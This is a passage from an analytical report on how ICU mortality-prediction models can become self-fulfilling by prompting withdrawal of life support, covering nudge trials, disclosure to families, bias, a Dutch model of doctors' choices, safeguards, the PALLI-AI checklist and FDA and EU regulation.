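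Three of the PONDER-ICU investigators, Kate Courtright, Scott Halpern and Jaspal Singh, responded to similar concerns on the GeriPal podcast. Halpern distinguished a nudge from "sludge", which deliberately makes one choice laborious, for example by setting a default that takes 27 clicks to undo. Courtright said that doctors did not have to answer the questions, and that professional societies already recommend offering such patients comfort care and life support as equal options. She compared the request for a reason to documenting why a patient with pneumonia did or didn't receive an antibiotic. Singh said that many doctors wanted to have these conversations but felt they lacked the permission, time or skill. He remembered the question appearing about once a day, which seems inconsistent with PulmCCM's account.

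Widera suggested that hospitals already nudge doctors and families towards aggressive treatment, because patients receive CPR and stay in intensive care unless someone decides otherwise, and Halpern agreed. In Halpern's earlier trials of advance directives, people tended to keep whichever option was preselected on the form, comfort care or life-prolonging treatment, and few changed their answer when they learned about the experiment. Halpern thinks that many people have no settled preference. If he is right, no form is neutral, but a family's agreement after a prompt is weaker evidence of what the patient would have wanted.

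Halpern told Smith and Widera that length of stay was part of the "business case" for palliative care when the trial began, and that patients and families also want shorter stays. He and Courtright have since sworn never to use length of stay as a main outcome again, because too many unrelated things affect it. PulmCCM's point is partly right, since the hospitals' interests did help to determine what the trial measured. But the researchers counted deaths as very long stays, so they could not have reported earlier deaths as a success.

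A default consultation is easier to defend than the comfort-care question by Halpern's definition. A consultation leaves every treatment available, and the specialist may recommend continuing them all. The comfort-care question makes yes the easier answer, because doctors must give a reason only if they answer no. Courtright's comparison with antibiotics works for patients who are almost certainly dying, but is much less convincing for a 50-year-old whose lungs may recover next week. An obvious possible harm is early withdrawal of treatment from a patient who would have recovered, though Halpern said that one would have to be creative to imagine how the prompts could harm anyone. Mortality was unchanged in 3,500 hospital stays, but this cannot exclude a small number of deaths from early withdrawal.

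### Telling families about the model

Keller's daughter met the palliative team because a computer had flagged her mother. The doctor later told her that about 70 of 100 such patients die, but could easily have let her think the estimate was the doctor's own judgment.

There is little evidence about what families want to know. *Human intuition or algorithm*, from the British terminal illness charity Marie Curie, quotes a patient who thought a prognostic tool would help doctors start a conversation they treat as "a big secret". Unlike that patient, most ICU patients cannot take part in the conversation, and their relatives may react differently to a number from a machine.

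Telling families about the prediction lets them question it. The daughter might ask whether the model took into account how active her mother had been, or how many of those 70 patients had died after doctors stopped treatment. If she didn't know that one had influenced the other, she might also take the doctor's opinion and the score as two separate reasons for pessimism. But telling her could also lead her to conclude that the hospital's computer had given up on her mother, or to trust the number too much.

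How much the hospital tells a family about the score should depend on how it uses the score. If the score only puts a patient on a list for a specialist to assess afresh, the hospital could explain that it uses software to find families who might need more support. If the doctor quotes the score or bases a recommendation on it, the family should hear where it came from and what it cannot show. This explanation matters even in England or Norway, where the doctor makes the final decision, because a family without a veto can still challenge the doctor's reasons.

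Families also need to know that they can decline the consultation without losing any treatment. Consenting to a consultation is separate from consenting to limit treatment, and a prompt should not lead anyone to confuse the two.

### Groups that received different care in the past

A model can perpetuate past undertreatment without using a patient's race, disability or language as an input. In the earlier example, the model gave patients over 80 a risk of 80% and younger patients 60%, only because doctors had withdrawn treatment more often from the older group. The same would happen if doctors had withdrawn treatment sooner from disabled patients, or from patients whose families didn't speak the doctors' language well enough to argue with them. Removing the group label would not solve the problem if other entries, such as a nursing home address, revealed much the same thing.

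A threshold of 70% would trigger prompts only for the older group in that example. The younger patients would be worse off if prompts bring better symptom control and more time with a specialist, and the older patients would be worse off if prompts lead to withdrawal of treatment. Comparing predicted with observed deaths in each group would reveal neither problem, because the predictions for both groups match the records.

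The bias could also produce too few prompts. If families in one group distrust doctors and more often insist on continuing treatment, fewer patients in that group will die after treatment is withdrawn. Their predicted mortality will be lower, and a hospital that relies on the predictions will offer them less palliative care.

Another problem is that some systems use disability as a warning sign. The triggers in the Duke study included difficulty with at least three basic daily activities and admission from a nursing facility. Someone who has lived contentedly with a severe disability for 20 years could meet both on every admission. Language could also distort the data, because a patient who doesn't understand a nurse's instructions may seem less conscious than she is, and a low level of consciousness raises the predicted risk in many mortality scores.

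These mechanisms are plausible, but the studies described so far do not show how large their effects are. The experiments on doctors tested how they respond to predictions but did not compare patients of different races or languages. The Duke survey of families' needs excluded relatives who could not complete it in English, so it cannot show whether prompts serve those families worse. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare both how accurately a model predicts deaths in each group and how often patients in each group recover when treatment continues.

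### A Dutch model of doctors' choices

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates what doctors would choose to do, whereas a mortality model estimates what will happen to a patient. The system was designed for the Netherlands, where doctors may legally stop treatment they consider futile.

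Doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals chose 12 criteria:

- age, frailty and life expectancy before admission
- whether the patient is deteriorating or merely failing to improve
- the burden of suffering and the expected length of stay
- expected lasting damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestive system
- whether the patient or family would accept the expected disability

The researchers invited 75 intensive care doctors, and 36 took part, including ten in specialist training. Each chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it for 25 invented patients. A statistical model converted these 900 choices into a weight for each criterion. A doctor can now enter a patient's details on a website and see what percentage of colleagues would probably choose each option.

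The model gives "continue" a score *C* and the one-week trial a score *T*, both relative to withdrawal, which scores zero. Then:

share who would continue = e^*C* ÷ (e^*C* + e^*T* + 1)

We can apply the published weights to a patient rather like Keller. This patient is 70 and slightly frail, had a life expectancy of one to five years before this illness, and is not improving. Her doctors expect moderate lung damage and poor kidney function without dialysis. These details give *C* = 2.5 and *T* = 1.3. Each of the other rows changes one detail.

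| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, would possibly accept disability | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Aged 85 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Severe neurological disability expected | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Would probably not accept disability | 24% | 26% | 50% |

The percentages are rough because the weights come from only 36 doctors, but they show that the patient's wishes matter a great deal. They also show that expected disability makes doctors more willing to withdraw treatment, even when the patient might accept the disability. This raises concern about how the system would treat disabled people.

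Across its full range, age had more influence than any other criterion. Doctors may not say so when asked for their reasons. In *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment*, 46 of 162 patients met doctors' criteria for withdrawal, and the doctors counted age as a criterion for only six of them. Yet the 46 were on average 12 years older than the other patients. They were also sicker, so age may not have been the reason. The Dutch method can reveal influences that doctors do not mention.

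#### What the Dutch system can justify

The system can give a doctor good reason to seek a second opinion before acting, for example if Keller's doctor wanted to withdraw treatment and the screen showed that only 6% of colleagues would. It can also help a team find out why its members disagree. One doctor may give more weight to frailty, as the doctors in training did in this study.

The system cannot justify the withdrawal of treatment itself, because agreement among doctors is not evidence that a patient will die. The invented cases stated the expected lung or brain damage as a fact, but at the bedside somebody has to predict it. If doctors are too pessimistic about an illness, they will enter a bleak outlook, and the system will show that most colleagues would stop treatment. The system avoids one source of self-fulfilling predictions because it does not learn from records of deaths. But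 the doctors who use it have learned from experience that does not reveal which withdrawals were mistaken.

The cases also did not name a disease and described the patient at a single moment, while real teams watch how a patient responds over days. Thoral and colleagues did not test whether the system improves decisions about real patients. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for Councyl, the company that developed the technology.

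The researchers acknowledge that the system could reinforce majority opinion, so it shows percentages without recommending an option. A doctor may still feel pressure on seeing that only 9% of colleagues would continue treatment, as in their published example. The majority might also have been different if other people had answered. In similar experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors to choose withdrawal, so the researchers recommend testing the model with the public and with organisations for ICU patients. Even then, a survey could not establish what Keller herself would want, and her doctors would still have to learn that from her daughter.

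## Ways to lower the risk

Hospitals can make self-fulfilling predictions less likely by changing what the doctor sees and how soon anyone may act on a prediction. Developers can change what the model predicts, and both can monitor for harm once the system is in use. Few studies have directly tested whether these safeguards reduce self-fulfilling predictions, so the case for them comes mainly from related research and from reasoning about how the harm arises.

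### The content of the prompt

The prompt's wording is the easiest thing to change. A prompt can direct staff to check for pain and breathlessness, find out what the patient would accept, and learn what the family has understood, rather than announce a likely death. It should not single out one treatment decision. In PONDER-ICU, more patients went to hospice when doctors had to answer a question about comfort care, even without a mortality model.

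Conversations about a patient's wishes don't seem to raise mortality much by themselves. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* pooled ten randomised trials and found a risk ratio for death of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08). In a unit where 36 of 100 patients die, the upper limit would mean about three more deaths per 100. One trial found more deaths in hospital, but the difference had gone by six months, which would fit some deaths having come earlier. The trials mainly tested communication and support, so they are weaker evidence about prompts from a model.

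Doctors are less likely to adopt the model's estimate if the prompt doesn't show it. The oncologists in the experiment by Parikh and colleagues readily adopted a predicted range in months, but the label "poor prognosis" hardly affected them. However, withholding the estimate also hides it from doctors who are more pessimistic than the model. Doctors who know the threshold is 50% can also work out that every flagged patient is above it. A hospital could make this harder by sending the same prompt for other reasons, such as a family's request or a long stay.

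Mora-Delgado and colleagues instead want developers to present a prognosis in a form that families can understand, preferably as a range or as best, worst and most likely cases. This makes sense if the doctor will discuss the prediction with the family anyway, but a system that only starts a review doesn't need to show a number.

A hospital can also forbid staff to give the score as a reason for withdrawing treatment. The doctor would have to record other grounds, such as the patient's wishes and response to treatment, and a colleague could confirm them. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record that reviewers can check. But a doctor influenced by a 70% mortality prediction may sincerely write "multiple organ failure, no improvement", so the ban does little if doctors can still see the score.

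People rely more on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else, so a list entry for the daily round may be safer than an alert that interrupts other work. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found that 19 of 24 non-interruptive nudges improved hospital care. However, the nudges concerned matters such as drug orders and scans, and only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias.

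### Waiting periods and time-limited trials

A waiting period gives staff time to find out that a prediction was wrong. For example, a hospital could rule out withdrawing life-sustaining treatment for three days after a prompt unless the patient has refused the treatment or is dying despite it. The support for waiting comes from brain injury, where guidelines already require a delay and studies suggest that some patients whose treatment was withdrawn early would have recovered if it had continued. Nobody has established the right period for pneumonia or sepsis. Staff may also treat the end of a fixed period as a deadline for deciding, even if the outlook is still unclear.

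A time-limited trial is more flexible. The ICU team and the patient or surrogate agree on a period of treatment and on what would count as improvement. At the end of that period, they continue treatment if the patient has responded and withdraw it if the treatment is failing. *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 article about very old patients, lists two advantages of these trials. Predictions become more stable as doctors observe the response to treatment, and families who were overwhelmed on admission have time to understand the illness and explain what the patient would want.

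These invented figures show what five days could achieve for 100 patients with Keller's 70% risk:

| Condition after five days of full treatment | Patients | Would survive if treatment continued |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 20 | 0 |
| Improving | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Not improving | 40 | 4 (10%) |

If treatment were withdrawn from everyone on the first day, 30 patients who would have survived would die. Waiting five days and withdrawing it only from those who are not improving would reduce that number to four, but the 70 patients who die anyway may spend up to five more days on machines. The mistakes would also stay hidden, because no one could tell after the four slow recoverers died that they would have lived with more treatment.

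*Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients* (Beil, Moreno and colleagues, 2024) reports that changes in a daily organ failure score can improve predictions. But a worsening trend is not conclusive. More than half of the patients who met one of Rogers and Fuller's rules for rising daily scores left hospital alive. The agreed signs of improvement should therefore be specific to the illness, such as needing less oxygen or a lower dose of vasopressors, rather than a lower mortality score.

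The extra treatment also uses beds. If 40 patients a year each stayed five days longer, they would need 200 bed-days, or just over half of one bed's capacity for the year. The burden on patients may matter more. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* examines whether such trials are right for people with a low chance of survival, and cites a study in which only 26% of patients aged 80 and over had regained their previous level of function after a year.

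Research on time-limited trials has often focused on overtreatment. Chang, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, planned a multicentre study to reduce treatment that brings no benefit. A shorter ICU stay would count as a success in such a study, but it would not show that the trials protect patients who could recover. To show that, researchers would have to count the patients who improved after the point when doctors would otherwise have stopped treatment.

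### Changing what the model predicts

Balcarcel and colleagues argue that ICU models should account for the effects of treatment and for the causal links between predictions, decisions and outcomes. Developers can start by treating withdrawal of treatment as a separate event. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 30 died despite full treatment, 40 died after withdrawal and 30 survived. An ordinary model gives a 70% risk of death. A model with separate events would give all three figures, showing the doctor that more than half of the 70% came from decisions to stop treatment.

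This requires accurate records of withdrawals but no guess about what would have happened without them. However, a doctor may mistake the 30% for the risk of death with continued treatment, although some of the other 40 would have died anyway. Predictions of withdrawal also reflect each hospital's habits. Mora-Delgado and colleagues warn that such models can build these habits into later decisions, so bedside staff should not treat a high predicted chance of withdrawal as advice.

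#### Risk under continued treatment

Estimating the risk if treatment continues is more ambitious. Developers have to use patients whose treatment did continue to fill in the missing outcomes of similar patients whose treatment doctors stopped. Suppose that all 100 patients reach the third day on full treatment, and the records show how each is doing then:

| Condition on day three | Patients | Treatment withdrawn | Treatment continued | Died despite treatment |
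|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 50 | 35 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Stable or better | 50 | 5 | 45 | 18 (40%) |

The developers apply the death rate among patients who continued treatment to everyone in the same row:

risk if treatment continues = (50 × 80% + 50 × 40%) ÷ 100 = 60%

This result falls between the 50% from leaving out the withdrawals and the 70% from counting them as ordinary deaths. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this calculation, the g-formula, to predict how prostate cancer would progress without treatment.

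The 60% is correct only under three assumptions:

- The records include everything that affected both the decision to withdraw and the chance of survival. *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation* sets out this condition for calculations that remove a competing event. It fails if doctors acted on something they never wrote down, such as a feeble cough. If the 35 patients were sicker than the 15 in the same row, the true risk is above 60%.
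- Some patients of every kind continued treatment. Here 15 patients stand in for 50. If doctors always withdraw treatment for a certain condition, the records contain no evidence about what would happen otherwise.
- "Continued treatment" has a clear meaning, which takes account of treatments that doctors withheld as well as those they stopped.

Developers cannot check the first assumption by collecting more of the same data, but they can show how much the estimate changes if the assumption is wrong.

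The displayed range should cover every value that the missing outcomes allow, here 30% to 70%. The usual statistical range ignores missing outcomes, so a model trained on many records might show "60%, plausible range 58% to 62%" and give a false impression of certainty. The range should also be wider for patients who differ from those in the training data. Beil and colleagues found that simple models trained on younger patients underestimated mortality in people aged 80 and over. They also cite a group of patients who were mostly in their nineties but only mildly frail, of whom 7% died within 30 days. Wide ranges are harder to explain to families, and a doctor may remember only the worse end.

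### Checking the system in use

A hospital can first run the model silently, calculating scores from live data without showing them to anyone treating patients. This lets staff find faults in the data feed, estimate the number of prompts and measure accuracy on local patients. It might have exposed the poor performance of Missouri's model before any doctor received an alert. A silent run delays the launch by some months and can't show how doctors will respond to prompts. Its results also still include deaths that followed doctors' decisions to stop treatment.

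Only a comparison with patients for whom no prompts are sent can show the effect of using the model. *Algorithmic prognostication in critical care* (Weissman and Liu, 2021) called for randomised tests of ICU predictions for this reason. A hospital can calculate every patient's score and send prompts for a random half of those above the threshold. But the same doctors would treat both groups and might carry new habits from one to the other. Randomising whole units reduces this problem but requires more patients.

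The results should cover more than accuracy and survival:

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal rate | Higher with prompts | More patients made an informed refusal |
| Time from admission to withdrawal | Shorter | Staff recognised dying patients sooner |
| Mode of death | More deaths after withdrawal, fewer despite full treatment | The same patients would have died anyway |
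| Agreement with patients' wishes | No better, although withdrawals have increased | Staff recorded wishes poorly |
| Accuracy | Higher AUC, with more deaths than predicted | The patients were sicker |

*Methodological management of end-of-life decision data in intensive care studies* reviewed 178 randomised trials from seven major journals and found that only 35% explained how they dealt with decisions to limit treatment. A Singapore study, *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, found that different characteristics predicted withholding and withdrawal, and recommended recording the two decisions separately.

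Agreement between treatment and patients' wishes is the most important of these measures and the hardest to obtain. Someone who doesn't know the score should ask the patient or surrogate about those wishes early in the stay, before a prediction can influence the answer. Reviewers can later compare the answer with the treatment the patient received.

#### When to switch the system off

Monitoring how often life support is withdrawn gives an earlier warning than monitoring deaths. If prompts raised withdrawals among flagged patients from 20% to 30%, a trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 70% to 73%, it would need about 3,500 in each group. The hypothetical ICU with 175 prompts a year would need over three years for the first comparison and about 40 for the second, so several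 hospitals would have to pool their data.

A hospital should decide before launch what would make it stop. It could suspend the prompts if any of these occurred:

- an audit finds that a doctor withdrew treatment mainly because of the score
- independent reviewers find more than an agreed number of patients who were improving when treatment stopped and had not refused it
- withdrawals become more frequent or earlier in the prompted group without better agreement with patients' wishes
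- survival at six months is lower in the prompted group by more than an agreed margin

Some of these alarms will be false, but ordinary care continues while a prompt is suspended, and doctors can still request a consultation. A high or rising AUC should never be a reason to ignore an alarm. The hospital should also switch the system off if it brings no benefit after a fair trial, because the prompts take up staff time.

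#### A group for retraining

If the system stays on, developers need some patients whose care it does not influence. The hospital could randomly exempt 10% of admissions from prompts and retrain the model only on them. These patients would still receive ordinary care but would miss any benefit of the prompts. A unit with 1,000 admissions and 150 deaths a year would have only about 15 deaths a year in the exempt group, so hospitals would again need to pool data.

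Doctors' habits could carry over to the exempt patients, which is a reason to exempt whole units. Either way, the exempt group keeps the model from learning from its own effects but does not remove the effects of doctors' predictions. Developers would still need to handle withdrawals as described above.

### The PALLI-AI checklist

In September 2026, Mora-Delgado and colleagues published PALLI-AI, a 22-item checklist for AI in palliative care. It covers a tool's purpose, its data, its effect on suffering, how it presents a prognosis, the role of families, who is accountable, and whether the tool improves care. Each item has one version for researchers writing a paper and another for developers building a tool.

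Three items concern self-fulfilling predictions most directly. Item 15 requires developers to prevent a prediction from silently triggering withdrawal of treatment, and researchers to explain how this is done. It is mandatory whenever a prediction influences decisions that could cause the predicted outcome, as is true of nearly any ICU mortality model in use. Item 18 requires a clinician's authorisation, an audit trail and a way to reverse the action before a tool starts or stops an end-of-life pathway. Item 19 requires a named person to be accountable for the tool, and monitoring for signs that it is hastening deaths.

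Item 18 of the checklist treats automatic enrolment as a warning sign because of what happened with the Liverpool Care Pathway, a framework for the care of dying people. Staff applied the pathway as a mandatory protocol, which contributed to harm, and an independent review led to its withdrawal. This is a problem for default orders, which have increased consultations more reliably than alerts. A default consultation fits the checklist better if it is only a conversation and any change in treatment needs a separate decision.

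The researchers tried the checklist on four published studies, including Mayo's randomised trial. No study adequately reported a safeguard for item 15 or item 19 where that item applied. Hospitals may have had safeguards that they didn't publish.

Three Spanish doctors proposed PALLI-AI, a 22-item checklist, without input from patients, families, developers or regulators. Comparative studies support only three of the items. The checklist has no pass mark, and item 15 does not specify which safeguard works. The doctors plan a formal consensus process with 30 to 45 participants, followed by tests of whether independent raters agree.

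### American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Its current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and made a minor correction to a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but the underlying law exempts software from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

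1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its recommendation independently.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or condition, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Clinical Decision Support Technology Implications Software*. The 2026 version is more lenient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software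 meets the other criteria.

Two of the FDA's examples resemble a mortality prompt. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that helps doctors and patients plan by estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it does intend to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

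Keller's model falls between these examples. A daily score from diagnoses and occasional blood results, used to suggest an unhurried review, resembles the transplant tool. A model that analyses hourly vital signs would probably count as a device, because the FDA regards hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. A bare message that a patient "may benefit from palliative care" would not meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor could not review its basis. A hospital might meet the criterion without showing the percentage if the prompt listed the patient's main risk factors and any missing data, and explained how developers built and tested the model.

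The FDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. But meeting the four criteria does not protect a hospital from self-fulfilling predictions, because a developer could fully describe a model's data and test results even if many of the recorded deaths followed withdrawal of life support.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. The Act covers medical devices because its Annex I lists the EU's device regulations, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* adds that this includes software that is itself a device, but not simple devices in the lowest class, which manufacturers certify themselves. A mortality model intended to guide ICU care would probably be high-risk, though this depends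 on its stated purpose and device class.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027. Meanwhile, a mortality model that qualifies as a medical device must still meet the EU's device rules.

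Systems on the market before these dates need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older model for years without meeting the new duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give examples to help developers classify their products. The Commission can also reduce duties that overlap with the device rules, so the requirements for a mortality model may change before 2028.
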